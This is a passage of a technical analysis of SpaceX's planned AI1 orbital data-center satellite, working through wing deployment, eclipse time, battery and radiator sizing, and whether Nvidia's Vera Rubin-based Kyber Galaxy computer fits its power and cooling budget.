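Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* notes that AI1's size is one reason it needs Starship. The rocket is 9 m in outer diameter and narrower inside, so the satellite has to launch with its wings and radiators folded. SpaceX has not explained how they would fold.

The simplest method is to hinge the panels together and fold them like an accordion. A wing 30 m long and 10 m deep could fold every 2.5 m into a stack of 12 panels. If each panel took up 1 cm, the stack would be 12 cm thick but still 10 m long. It could not lie flat across Starship's cargo bay, so SpaceX would have to load it upright or fold each wing in a second direction as well. With thin, flexible cells, SpaceX could also fold up or roll up a flexible array. Either could take less space than rigid panels, but the array would need a separate frame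 or mast to hold it flat in orbit.

Each fold adds a part that has to work the first time. Hinges can jam, latches can fail to close, and a loose cable can catch on a panel. The radiators are harder to unfold than the panels because their joints also have to carry coolant without leaking. If one wing failed to open, AI1 would lose half its power and be left lopsided. In 1973 the US space station Skylab lost one of its two main solar wings during launch, and debris held the other nearly shut. Astronauts cut that wing free, but no crew could do the same for AI1.

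Mass production makes such a failure easier to tolerate. If one wing in 200 failed to open, about one satellite in 100 would be affected, or roughly 70 a year at SpaceX's one-gigawatt goal. The company could absorb that loss and correct the fault in later satellites. It could also open the wings at a low altitude, where drag would soon bring down any satellite whose wings failed to open.

### Why long wings limit turning

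A long, light wing bends easily and sways slowly. For a simple beam fixed at one end, the rate of swaying falls with the square of the length, so a wing twice as long sways a quarter as fast, all else equal. The rate rises with the square root of the stiffness and falls with the square root of the mass per meter. Stiffening the supporting structure speeds up the swaying but usually adds mass.

This may be part of the reason SpaceX changed the satellite's shape between March and June. PVTIME's *SpaceX Unveils 170-Metre Space Solar Arrays* (2026) reports a length of almost 170 m for the March design. At 250 W/m², that 100 kW design would need 400 m² of panel, which would be only about 2.4 m deep over that length. Each AI1 wing is less than half as long but more than three times as deep. With equally stiff supports, it would sway about three times as fast, even though each meter of wing carries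 more panel mass. Shorter wings are therefore easier to control, although SpaceX has not given this as its reason.

Slow swaying limits how quickly the satellite can turn. When the central body starts to rotate, the wings lag behind and bend, and there is no air to damp the motion. If a wing takes ten seconds to sway back and forth once, a one-second push would disturb it much more than a push that builds up and dies away over a minute, so a large turn would probably take minutes. The wings also make the satellite harder to turn, because mass at the tip resists rotation four times as much as the same mass halfway along.

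AI1 should seldom need to turn quickly. It would have to rotate only about 1° a day to follow the Sun. Keeping the same side toward the Earth as well would require rotating about 3.7° a minute, but a steady rotation does not keep shaking the wings. Avoiding a collision could require a larger turn to point the thrusters, although operators usually have hours of warning. Even a slight sway can move the narrow beam of a laser link off a distant satellite, but small steerable mirrors can correct for slow movements.

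Sudden temperature changes can also make the wings sway. When a satellite enters the Earth's shadow, the sunlit side of its structure cools quickly and shrinks, which can make a long wing bend or twitch. The reverse happens when it returns to sunlight. This would affect AI1 about 15 times a day, but only during the weeks when its orbit crosses the shadow.

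## How much of the generated power reaches the computer

AI1's computer draws 120 kW on average, which is 80% of the solar array's 150 kW rating and leaves 30 kW for the rest of the satellite. At its 150 kW peak, the computer would use all of the array's rated power, leaving none for the pumps, lasers, thrusters and control electronics. The June figures also do not appear to account for time in the Earth's shadow.

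### What the rest of the satellite uses

Physics sets limits on some parts of the housekeeping load, and typical values for spacecraft equipment give a plausible range for the others.

A coolant pump's power depends on how much liquid it moves and how strongly the pipes resist the flow. TechSpot considers ammonia a more plausible coolant than water. A kilogram of liquid ammonia absorbs about 4.7 kilojoules for each degree Celsius it warms. If the ammonia warms by 20 °C as it passes through the computer, carrying away 120 kW of heat takes about 1.3 kg per second, or roughly two liters. Pushing that flow against 2.5 bar of resistance takes about 0.5 kW, so a pump with 45% efficiency would draw about 1.2 kW.

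Pumping power could vary a good deal with the design. It falls to 0.3 kW if the coolant warms by 30 °C, the resistance is 1 bar and the pump is 50% efficient. With a 10 °C rise, 3 bar and 40% efficiency, it reaches 3.2 kW. The redundant loops add little to the power draw if the spare pumps stand idle.

Thrusters use very little power on average once the satellite is in its working orbit. The argon thruster on SpaceX's V2 Mini Starlink satellites draws 4.2 kW and produces 0.17 newtons of thrust, according to figures SpaceX gave in 2023. The drag on AI1's panels at 600 km is typically about a thousandth of a newton, so one such thruster could cancel it by firing for eight or nine minutes a day, an average of about 25 W. In air 20 times as dense, which AI1 might encounter in a lower orbit when the Sun is active, the average would be 0.5 kW.

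The climb after launch and the disposal at the end take much more energy. SpaceX told the FCC in its May letter that each satellite would reserve enough propellant to change its speed by at least 50 m/s during disposal. A single V2 Mini thruster would have to fire for about ten days to change the speed of the 3,000 kg satellite in that letter by 50 m/s. But the computer doesn't have to run during the climb or disposal, so the thrusters wouldn't take power it needs.

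SpaceX rates its current Starlink lasers at up to 200 gigabits per second, so AI1 would need five links to reach the roughly one terabit per second Musk mentioned. Assuming each terminal draws 100 to 300 W, including the motors that aim it, the five together would need 0.5 to 1.5 kW. Flight computers, star trackers, reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the satellite) and heaters might take another 0.5 to 2 kW, which is also an assumption.

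The largest share of the power that doesn't reach the computer is probably lost in the cables and converters between the array and the computer. A total loss of 3% would be very good for a satellite this size, and 8% would be ordinary.

The table adds these up for a computer running at its 120 kW average.

| Use | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pumps | 0.3 kW | 3.2 kW | Calculated for ammonia |
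| Thrusters, average in the working orbit | 0.03 kW | 0.5 kW | Calculated from the V2 Mini thruster |
| Laser links | 0.5 kW | 1.5 kW | Assumed, five terminals |
| Control electronics, pointing and heaters | 0.5 kW | 2.0 kW | Assumed |
| Conversion and cable losses | 3.8 kW | 11.1 kW | Assumed, 3% to 8% of array output |
| Total | 5.1 kW | 18.3 kW | |

The array therefore has to produce between 125 and 138 kW to give the computer 120 kW. A new 150 kW array in full sunlight can do that with 12 to 25 kW to spare.

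At the computer's 150 kW peak, the satellite needs 156 to 172 kW, and the battery has to supply the 6 to 22 kW that the array cannot. This demand is small if the peaks are short, since ten minutes at full load would take at most 4 kWh. AI1 could therefore run the computer at 150 kW in bursts, but its array could not sustain that load all day.

### Cooling power compared with the ground

SpaceX claims that AI satellites cut the power overhead of cooling by an order of magnitude, but gives no supporting numbers. A rough test is possible using the estimates of pump power, which range from 0.25% to 2.7% of the computer's average draw, with a middle estimate of 1%.

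A typical data center on the ground uses 1.5 to 1.6 kW for each kilowatt its computers draw, and most of the extra goes to cooling. If cooling adds 30%, the satellite's pumps would use about one-eleventh as much power for the same amount of computing, even at the high estimate. The most efficient large data centers use only about 1.1 kW per kilowatt of computing, with perhaps 0.06 kW of that for cooling. To use a tenth as much power for cooling as these data centers, the satellite's pumps could draw no more than about 0.7 kW in total. That is possible, but at the middle estimate of 1.2 kW they would use a sixth as much.

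SpaceX's claim is therefore reasonable next to an average data center but optimistic next to the best new ones, which are the more relevant comparison for AI work. The saving over the best ones is also small. Cutting cooling from 6% of the computer's power to 1% would save about 6 kW on AI1, roughly half of the cable and converter losses in the high case.

### How long the satellite spends in shadow

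Like SpaceX, Smith (2026) writes in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that data centers in sun-synchronous orbits have continuous access to the Sun's energy. A short calculation shows to what extent this is true at 600 km.

It treats the Earth's shadow as a cylinder with the same radius as the Earth, stretching away from the Sun. A satellite on the night side is in shadow when its distance from the cylinder's axis is less than that radius. For a circular orbit, this gives the share of each orbit that the satellite spends in the dark:

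shadow fraction = arccos[ √(h² + 2Rh) ÷ ((R + h) × cos β) ] ÷ 180°

Here R is the Earth's radius of 6,378 km, h is the altitude and β is the beta angle. At 600 km, the square root is 2,831 km and R + h is 6,978 km, so the expression in brackets is 0.406 ÷ cos β. When β is above about 66°, this expression is greater than 1, so the arccosine has no solution and the satellite stays in sunlight.

When β is zero, the shadow fraction is 36.7% (the arccosine of 0.406, which is 66.1°, divided by 180°). The satellite therefore spends about 35 minutes of each 96.7-minute orbit in the dark.

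In an exact dawn–dusk orbit, the tilts of the Earth's axis (23.4°) and of the orbit (7.8° past the poles) add up to 31.2° around one solstice, and β drops to 90° − 31.2°, or 58.8°. The expression in brackets is then 0.783, the shadow fraction is 21.4%, and the eclipse lasts 20.7 minutes. Around the other solstice, the tilts partly cancel, β stays above 74°, and there are no eclipses.

The eclipse season lasts 90 to 95 days. It begins when the Sun is about 16° from the equator on the unfavorable side and ends when the Sun returns to 16°. The season runs from early May to early August for a satellite that crosses the equator northward at 6 p.m., and from early November to early February for one that crosses northward at 6 a.m.

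SpaceX has not said which of these it would use. Its March filing showed one plane in each sun-synchronous shell, and the May letter showed two. If satellites in one plane went north at dawn and those in the other went north at dusk, the two planes' eclipse seasons would fall half a year apart, and at least half of the satellites would always be in uninterrupted sunlight. But satellites in the two planes would travel in nearly opposite directions at the same altitude, which would make any collision far more violent. SpaceX may prefer two planes whose satellites travel in the same direction.

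Over a year, a satellite in this orbit at 600 km is in sunlight about 96% of the time, less than the "more than 99%" that Converge Digest reported from SpaceX's filings. At 1,000 km the yearly figure is 98.5% and the longest eclipse is about 13 minutes, but a dawn–dusk orbit reaches 99% only at roughly 1,100 km. The January application covered altitudes up to 2,000 km, so the claim was true for part of that range, but it isn't true for any shell that the FCC authorized in November, the highest of which is at 1,002 km.

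In the sun-synchronous shells that SpaceX can fill first, at 565 to 585 km, the longest eclipse lasts about 21.2 minutes, slightly longer than at 600 km.

In the shells tilted about 30° from the equator, satellites at 550 to 568 km would spend 26 to 36 minutes of every orbit in the dark, all year. SpaceX wrote in the technical attachment to its application that it chose its orbits to maximize the time in which the satellites can generate solar power and to meet the world's changing demand for AI computing. The first reason explains the sun-synchronous shells but not the 30° ones.

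### The energy balance over one orbit

An array's average output over an orbit is its output in sunlight multiplied by the share of the orbit spent in sunlight. For a new 150 kW array at 600 km, before any losses:

150 kW × (1 − 0.214) ≈ 118 kW in the worst dawn–dusk orbit

150 kW × (1 − 0.367) ≈ 95 kW at a beta angle of zero

Both figures assume that the panels face the Sun directly. If SpaceX instead kept them exactly edge-on to the air all year to reduce drag, the slanting light would lower the 118 kW to about 101 kW.

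The array's power also depends slightly on whether the satellite crosses the equator northward at 6 a.m. or 6 p.m., because this determines whether its eclipses fall around the December or the June solstice. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, so stronger sunlight partly offsets the December eclipses. In the worst orbit, the array would average about 122 kW with eclipses around the December solstice and 114 kW with eclipses around the June solstice.

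Running the computer at a steady 120 kW takes 193 kWh per orbit. The housekeeping load and the energy lost in charging and discharging the battery raise the satellite's total need to between 204 and 228 kWh. In the worst dawn–dusk orbit, the array produces 190 kWh, which is 14 to 38 kWh too little.

A bigger battery would not help, because a battery only moves energy from one part of the orbit to another. The computer would have to average no more than about 112 kW over the worst orbit with the low housekeeping estimates, or 99 kW with the high ones. The shortfall would last about 65 days a year in the low case and 90 in the high case, less than the full eclipse season, because the eclipses at its start and end are short.

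The problem is much larger at a beta angle of zero, where the array would have to produce 190 kW in sunlight to support an average of 120 kW, even with no losses and no housekeeping load. A satellite for the 30° shells therefore needs a larger array or a smaller computer than AI1 has.

### Carrying a battery or slowing the computer

To keep the computer at 120 kW through the longest dawn–dusk eclipse, the battery must deliver:

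120 kW × 20.7 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 41 kWh

This is a little less than the battery of a small electric car holds, but a satellite can't use its battery's full capacity on every cycle. AI1 would go through about 1,400 eclipses a year, or some 7,000 over five years, and lithium-ion cells wear out sooner when each discharge is deep. If SpaceX limited the deepest discharges to 40–60% of capacity, the satellite would need a 69–104 kWh battery. A finished spacecraft battery pack might store 150–200 watt-hours per kilogram, so the battery's mass would be about 350–690 kg.

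At 70 kW per ton, a 150 kW satellite would have a mass of about 2.1 tons, and the battery would make up between a sixth and a third of that. The satellite would need the battery only for a three-month season, and even then the computer would have to slow down because the array could not fully recharge the battery.

At a beta angle of zero, the same computer would need 71 kWh from the battery in every eclipse, about 15 times a day all year. That is about 27,000 cycles over five years, so each discharge would have to be shallower. If each one used 30% of the battery's capacity, the battery would weigh between 1.2 and 1.6 tons.

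The alternative is to slow the computer down during eclipses. If it dropped to 30 kW during the longest eclipse, it would need only about 10 kWh and a battery of 90 to 170 kg, plus a little for housekeeping. The computer would average about 101 kW over that orbit. In sunlight, the array would have to supply 134 to 150 kW to run the computer at 120 kW and recharge the battery, which a new array can just supply.

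Even switching the computer off completely in every eclipse would lose only about 4% of the year's computing. On mass alone, slowing it down during eclipses is clearly the better choice.

This works better for inference than for training. SpaceX could send new inference requests to other satellites in sunlight. Training a large model across many satellites is harder because each one regularly waits for results from the others, and in the worst weeks a fifth of the satellites in an orbital plane would be in shadow at any moment. Chips and solder joints also age faster when they repeatedly cool and warm. Keeping the computer at 30 kW instead of switching it off would reduce this wear.

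The satellite needs some battery capacity in any case. In the May letter, SpaceX listed the battery assemblies among the parts without sufficient backup, and said that a debris strike on one of them could leave a satellite unable to carry out its planned disposal. The satellite therefore has to keep some charge in reserve, so the computer can't use the whole battery. A battery large enough to support long peaks in the July design could also carry part of the load through an eclipse, but SpaceX has not said how long the peaks last.

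### What "120 kW average" means

SpaceX has not explained in detail how it arrived at an average of 80% of the peak. Several explanations fit the number, and they imply different things about what the satellite can do.

The company's statements suggest a simple explanation, that AI computers rarely run at full power. Dahl's reference to xAI's workloads and Musk's remark about the GB300 rack both concern the computer. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript of the June video, neither man mentions shadow, housekeeping or aging panels.

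The July redesign also supports this reading. The average fell to 64% of the peak, and Musk justified this by citing how hard GPUs work during inference. If the ratio had come from the orbit or the solar cells, a different computer would not have changed it.

The eclipse calculation most likely comes close to 120 kW by coincidence. The array's average output over the worst orbit would be 118 kW at 600 km and 120 kW at about 660 km, which is within the range Musk gave. But after losses, the computer would receive only 99 to 112 kW at 600 km, and SpaceX describes the sunlight as continuous.

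Housekeeping doesn't explain the missing 20%, because 120 kW and 150 kW are both figures for the compute payload, not the whole satellite. The 30 kW difference is also about 1.6 times the high estimate for housekeeping.

Aging is harder to rule out. The array's estimated output after five years, about 123 kW, is again close to 120 kW, but housekeeping would leave only 106 to 118 kW for the computer. SpaceX has not linked its average to the end of the satellite's life, though it may have sized the array with aging in mind.

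Musk's wording adds some uncertainty about the 120 kW figure. In the video he called it "sustained power", which could mean a level the satellite can hold for as long as its operators want. Dahl and the Starmind page describe it as "average", which means the computer uses more than 120 kW at some times and less at others.

With a new array in full sunlight, AI1 could meet either definition. If its panels age like Source Energy's, it could continue to do so outside the eclipse season for about four and a half years in the low housekeeping case and about two years in the high case. After that, the computer would have to average less than 120 kW unless the array were larger than 150 kW.

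Some evidence points to a larger array. The satellite described in SpaceX's May letter has a total area of 800 m², including 100 m² for the body and radiator. That leaves about 700 m² for the solar array, compared with the 600 m² calculated from the June figures. At 250 W/m², the larger array would produce 175 kW, enough to cover the June computer's peak and the housekeeping load together, even in the high case. The July computer's 160 kW average would require about as much, between 166 and 183 kW with housekeeping.

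SpaceX doesn't name AI1 in the letter, and it may have rounded the areas up to be cautious about collisions. It uses the same dimensions for the sun-synchronous and 30° shells, so the dimensions could describe a generic satellite. But the letter came only ten days before the video, and an array of that size would remove most of the difficulty with the June numbers.

### The power budget

The table below assumes the 150 kW array. The low case uses the low housekeeping estimates and loses 5% of the energy that passes through the battery. The high case uses the high estimates and a 10% battery loss. Each row shows the steady power the computer could draw if the battery were large enough to carry it through any eclipse. The yearly figure is an average over both seasons, and the five-year figures assume the array's output has fallen to 123 kW.

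| Condition at 600 km | Average array output | Left for the computer, low case | Left for the computer, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New array, full sunlight | 150 kW | 144 kW | 131 kW |
| New array, dawn–dusk orbit, average over a year | 143 kW | 138 kW | 124 kW |
| New array, longest dawn–dusk eclipse | 118 kW | 112 kW | 99 kW |
| New array, beta angle of zero | 95 kW | 89 kW | 77 kW |
| After five years, full sunlight | 123 kW | 118 kW | 106 kW |
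| After five years, longest dawn–dusk eclipse | 97 kW | 91 kW | 80 kW |

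## Whether the radiators and the planned Nvidia computer fit the budget

A new AI1 in full sunlight could supply its computer with 131 to 144 kW. The computer can keep using that power only if the radiators shed heat as fast as the chips produce it. If they can't, the coolant warms, then the chips, which slow down to avoid overheating until they produce no more heat than the radiators can shed. A satellite with enough electricity for a heavy job may therefore still have to run it more slowly, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) points out.

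The slowdown would be delayed because the computer, coolant and radiators have to heat up first, which makes short peaks much easier to cool than long ones. Suppose these parts together store about as much heat per degree as a ton of aluminum. If the computer's power rose from 120 to 150 kW, they would warm by almost 2 °C in the first minute and about 11 °C in ten minutes, then level off about 17 °C hotter than before.

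### How hot the radiators have to run

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a warm surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the absolute temperature in kelvins (Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with an ideal emitter, which has a value of 1. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

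SpaceX gives AI1 110 m² of radiator, which could mean two things. If that is the area of the panels and they radiate from both faces, the radiating area is 220 m². If SpaceX counted both faces, or if only one face radiates, it is 110 m². In the second case, shedding 120 kW requires:

T⁴ = 120,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 110) ≈ 2.14 × 10¹⁰

T ≈ 382 K, or 109 °C

With 220 m², the temperature falls to 48 °C.

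The radiators also have to shed the heat they absorb from their surroundings. The Earth emits about 237 W/m² of infrared light on average, and a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. At 600 km, a radiator face pointing straight down absorbs about 178 W/m², or 20 kW over 110 m². If AI1 instead flew with its radiators edge-on to the Earth, the two faces together would absorb about 12 kW, but the satellite would experience more drag.

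Direct sunlight matters only if the radiators drift from their edge-on position. At 5° off, about 13 kW of sunlight would fall on them, and a reflective coating might absorb 2 to 4 kW of that. Sunlight reflected from the Earth normally adds only a few hundred watts, because the ground beneath a dawn–dusk orbit is in twilight. It could briefly reach 4 kW around the solstice when the eclipses occur. The solar panels also add roughly 1.2 kW for every 1% of the radiators' view that they fill.

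The table gives the average surface temperature with and without the Earth's infrared heat. The lower end of each range is for radiators edge-on to the Earth.

| Heat from the computer | 110 m² radiating | 110 m², with Earth's heat | 220 m² radiating | 220 m², with Earth's heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 109 °C | 114–117 °C | 48 °C | 56–61 °C |
| 150 kW | 131 °C | 135–138 °C | 67 °C | 73–77 °C |

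The 110 m² reading is almost certainly wrong. Without a heat pump, the chips would have to be well above 109 °C for their heat to flow to the radiators, but processors normally have to stay below about 100 °C. A heat pump could raise the temperature of the heat before it reached the radiators. But at half the ideal efficiency, it would need nearly 50 kW of electricity to lift 120 kW of heat from 50 °C to 115 °C, and AI1's array doesn't have that much power to spare.

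SpaceX's June assumption that two-sided radiators reject about 1,400 W per square metre of panel also suggests a radiating area of 220 m², counting both sides. At that rate, 110 m² of panel would reject about 154 kW, close to the computer's peak draw.

### The coolant that AI racks accept

Nvidia designed its current AI rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, to take coolant at 45 °C. According to an Nvidia technical post, warm coolant lets data centers rely more on outside air and less on chillers. In orbit, it also allows smaller radiators.

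The rack's cooling also suits a satellite. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that liquid removes all the heat from the compute trays, the flat modules that hold the processors. In the older GB300 rack, which SpaceX used as its model in June, fans removed about 15% of the heat. Fans can't remove heat in a vacuum, so an engineer adapting a GB300 would have had to redesign that part of the cooling.

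To compare 45 °C with the radiator temperatures, assume that the coolant warms by 20 °C in the computer and that the radiator surface is 5 °C cooler than the coolant inside it. The surface is then on average 5 °C warmer than the coolant arriving at the computer. Under these assumptions, the radiators could shed the following amounts of computer heat:

| Coolant temperature at the computer's inlet | Average radiator surface | Computer heat shed |
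|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 50 °C | 103–111 kW |
| 55 °C | 60 °C | 119–127 kW |
| 65 °C | 70 °C | 136–144 kW |
| 75 °C | 80 °C | 155–163 kW |

With coolant at 45 °C, AI1's radiators can remove slightly less heat than the computer produces at its June average power. Removing 120 kW would require either coolant at 51 to 56 °C or 119 to 128 m² of radiator panel at Nvidia's coolant temperature. Removing a sustained 150 kW would require coolant at about 70 °C, far above the ground rack's limit.

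These estimates are somewhat optimistic. Real panels are cooler between the coolant pipes than directly over them. If that reduced the heat they radiate by 10%, the surface would have to run 8 or 9 °C hotter to compensate. Converters and control electronics may also add a few kilowatts of heat to the same coolant. On the other hand, if the coolant flowed more slowly and warmed by 30 °C instead of 20 °C, it could enter the computer 5 °C cooler for the same radiator temperature.

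Nvidia has not published a coolant limit for its space hardware and could set one above 45 °C, although hotter chips waste more power and wear out sooner. SpaceX's 110 m² of radiator is a reasonable size for an average of 120 kW, with no margin, but is too small for a continuous 150 kW. This fits SpaceX's description of 150 kW as a peak.

### The Space Station's radiators

The International Space Station sheds roughly 70 kW of heat through 422 m² of radiator, according to a SemiAnalysis figure that Tom's Hardware quoted. That is 166 W/m². AI1 would need to shed 1,091 W/m² at its average load, more than six times the station's rate, and over eight times that rate at its peak load.

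Temperature explains much of this gap. The station's ammonia has to be cold enough to cool the cabin as well as the equipment, so it leaves the radiators at only about 3 °C. A panel face at 4 °C emits about 300 W/m², compared with about 635 W/m² at 61 °C. Absorbed heat also cancels a larger share of what a cold radiator emits. If a panel at 4 °C replaced AI1's radiators and faced the Earth, it would shed a net total of about 420 W/m².

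That is still two and a half times the station's figure, mainly because the 70 kW is the system's required load, not the most its panels could emit. The station's radiators work beside large modules and solar arrays, in an orbit where the Sun's direction keeps changing. They must also allow for coatings that age over decades in space. SpaceX can avoid some of these constraints by choosing a dawn–dusk orbit, a five-year life and no crew.

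The comparison shows that SpaceX has allowed little margin for AI1's radiators, but not that they break any physical limit. The station's record also supports Hugh Lewis's warning about pumped cooling, since astronauts had to replace failed ammonia pump units during spacewalks in 2010 and 2013.

### The computer Nvidia has announced

In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of computers in orbit, "We have to figure out how to cool these systems," and added that many engineers were working on it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

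On December 1, Nvidia (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of the Vera Rubin rack for orbit that it is designing with SpaceX. It has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) as the ground rack, linked to work as one computer. GeekRadar reports that the parts plug into a shared circuit board, which replaces the internal cabling and helps pack 18 compute modules and nine switching modules into a small box. The design tolerates radiation and can recover when a particle disrupts a chip, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin NVL72 Space Computing Platform in Partnership With SpaceX*.

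In a technical post the same day, Nvidia (2026) set a target of one-third of the ground rack's mass and volume. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck told reporters that the space version weighs about half a metric ton. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) found it unclear whether that figure includes the radiators. It probably does not, because Nvidia says on its product page that its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling.

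Nvidia is aiming for a launch in 2027. It puts the computer's speed at up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in a format that stores each number in four bits. Nvidia lists the same peak speed for the ground rack, and reaching it depends on the chips skipping many calculations involving zeros. Without that shortcut, the listed speed is 2.52 exaflops. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt how well the shortcut will work in practice.

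Nvidia has not said how much power Kyber Galaxy uses, so any estimate of whether AI1 can run it has to start from the ground rack's power use.

### How much power the ground rack uses

The Vera Rubin rack needs more power than the roughly 140 kW Musk gave for a GB300. *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, from valley.town, gives 180 to 220 kW for the rack, compared with 120 to 140 kW for the previous generation.

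Nvidia's own figures are more precise. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026), an October datasheet lists 227 kW for the rack in MaxP, 187 kW in MaxQ and 156 kW in MaxLPS. Nvidia defines MaxP as the setting for maximum speed and MaxQ as the one that gives the most work per watt. MaxLPS is a system that shares power among many racks. The server maker Supermicro also plans for the highest figure, offering cooling sized for 227 kW per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

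These are planning figures, and Nvidia says such ratings do not predict what a real workload will draw. Its tests support this. With the DeepSeek-R1 language model, Nvidia had to reserve 136 kW for a Vera Rubin rack under ordinary power management and 101 kW under MaxLPS, with no loss of output.

The table compares these figures with SpaceX's numbers for the June design, which averages 120 kW and peaks at 150 kW, and the July design, which averages about 160 kW and peaks at about 250 kW.

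| Rack and setting | Power | June design | July design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, Musk's figure | about 140 kW | Within the peak | Within the average |
| Vera Rubin, MaxP | 227 kW | Too much | Within the peak |
| Vera Rubin, MaxQ | 187 kW | Too much | Within the peak |
| Vera Rubin, MaxLPS | 156 kW | Slightly too much | Within the average |
| Vera Rubin, DeepSeek-R1 test, ordinary management | 136 kW | Within the peak | Within the average |
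| Vera Rubin, DeepSeek-R1 test, MaxLPS | 101 kW | Within the average | Within the average |

An unmodified Vera Rubin rack does not fit the June satellite's budget at any of the three datasheet settings, but it might fit when running certain workloads.

The lowest figures deserve some caution, because MaxLPS saves power partly by letting a busy rack use power that neighboring racks don't need, which isn't possible on a satellite with one rack. Even with MaxLPS, Nvidia tells data centers to size each rack's wiring and local cooling for the full MaxP load. On AI1, the battery would have to cover the computer's bursts.

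Kyber Galaxy may also need less power than the ground rack for the same computing, because it could omit most of the network cards. Each ground rack has 144 high-speed cards, which together can send about 115 terabits a second to other racks. AI1's lasers would carry only about one terabit a second, so most of those cards would be unused. If each card and its optical parts draw 50 to 75 W, removing nearly all of them would save 7 to 11 kW. This is an inference, since Nvidia has not listed Kyber Galaxy's network hardware.

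### Running all 72 chips more slowly

The simplest way to fit the rack into the June budget is to limit the power of its GPUs. Chu and colleagues report that each Rubin GPU draws up to 2,300 W at MaxP and 1,800 W at MaxQ. The chips are identical; software sets the limit, and operators can choose others below 2,300 W. Several large operators have run earlier GPUs at reduced power to get more work per watt.

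At MaxQ, the GPUs draw about 130 kW of the rack's 187 kW, and everything else draws the other 57 kW. If that 57 kW stayed the same, each GPU could draw about 1,290 W in a 150 kW rack and 870 W in a 120 kW rack.

In many cases, speed would fall by less than power. A chip running at a lower clock speed can also use a lower voltage, and its power falls with the square of the voltage. In the best case, power falls with the cube of the speed, so a chip running 20% slower needs only about half the power. But once the voltage has reached its minimum, further cuts in power reduce speed roughly in proportion. Going from MaxQ to MaxP raises the rack's power by about 20%, and Chu and colleagues say speed rises by much less.

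For work limited by arithmetic, such as most training, these two cases give rough bounds. A 150 kW rack would run at 56% to 82% of its full-power speed, and a 120 kW rack at 38% to 72%. Each true value is probably well inside its range, because part of a GPU's power goes to memory and to current that leaks even when the chip is idle.

Inference often loses much less output at lower power. To produce each new word or word fragment, a language model has to read large amounts of data from memory, which leaves the arithmetic units idle part of the time, so slowing them down reduces output only a little. This may explain how Nvidia cut the power in its DeepSeek-R1 test by a quarter without losing output. Inference is the work Nvidia and SpaceX emphasize for orbit, so a lower power setting would suit Starmind better than a training center.

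Even a slowed Rubin rack would usually be faster than the GB300 rack in the June plan. Chu and colleagues' figures imply about 15 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) for each GB300 GPU without the zero-skipping shortcut, compared with 35 for Rubin. The next table gives peak speeds for arithmetic-limited work, also without the shortcut, and assumes that Nvidia's speeds apply at MaxP.

| Computer | Rack power | Peak speed |
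|---|---|---|
| 72 GB300 GPUs | about 140 kW | 1.1 exaflops |
| 72 Rubin GPUs at MaxP | 227 kW | 2.5 exaflops |
| 72 Rubin GPUs, rack limited to 150 kW | 150 kW | 1.4–2.1 exaflops |
| 72 Rubin GPUs, rack limited to 120 kW | 120 kW | 1.0–1.8 exaflops |
| 44 Rubin GPUs at MaxP | about 139 kW | 1.5 exaflops |

### Flying fewer chips

The last row of the table shows the option of saving power by using fewer compute trays. The ground rack has 18 trays with four GPUs each. Dividing its full 227 kW evenly, including the shared switches, gives about 12.6 kW per tray, so 11 trays would fit within 150 kW. The satellite would then have 39% less peak speed and fast memory than the full rack, and the smaller memory would limit the size of the models it could run.

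A smaller computer at full power would have much less memory, so it looks worse for most inference than 72 GPUs running below full speed. Its advantages are lower cost and mass, since SpaceX would not buy and launch chips that it could never run at full speed.

Nvidia offers a much smaller Kyber Galaxy, in the class of its Vera Rubin NVL4. According to the company's June datasheet, that system has four GPUs and two CPUs, with a peak inference speed of 0.2 exaflops. At 1,800 W each, the GPUs would draw about 7 kW. This would be a sensible computer for an Earth-observation satellite, but it would use only a small fraction of AI1's power and provide one-eighteenth of the peak speed.

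SpaceX seems unlikely to use either version. Nvidia specifies 72 GPUs for the computer it is designing with SpaceX, which had already chosen a 72-GPU Rubin system by August.

### Enlarging the satellite

SpaceX could instead give the computer more power, and Musk's July figures suggest this is the plan. His 250 kW peak is about 10% more than the ground rack's 227 kW. If GPUs average two-thirds of their peak power during inference, as he said, a 227 kW rack would average 151 kW, a little under his figure of 160 kW. The July figures match a Vera Rubin rack at its highest setting much better than the June figures do.

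This option would reduce computing speed little or not at all, but SpaceX would have to enlarge the radiators as well as the solar array. At an average of 160 kW, the June radiators would have a surface temperature of about 80 °C, with coolant at about 75 °C. To supply the computer with coolant at 45 °C, AI1 would need 159 to 171 m² of radiator, about 50% more than the 110 m² that Basenor still listed in August. Running at 227 kW continuously would require more than twice the June area.

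A battery can supply the electricity for a peak, but the radiators still have to shed the extra heat, and the hardware can absorb only a few minutes' worth. At 250 kW, a computer on the June radiators would produce over 100 kW more heat than they could shed. The system would warm by 6 or 7 °C a minute at first, so the computer would have to slow down within minutes.

The most likely solution is a larger satellite with a power limit below MaxP for most work. An average budget of 160 kW would cover the loads in Nvidia's DeepSeek-R1 test, even under ordinary power management, and the battery could supply short bursts at higher power. At 136 kW, the satellite would need 135 to 146 m² of radiators with coolant at 45 °C. At 101 kW, the June radiators would be enough.

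## How AI1 compares with spacecraft that have flown

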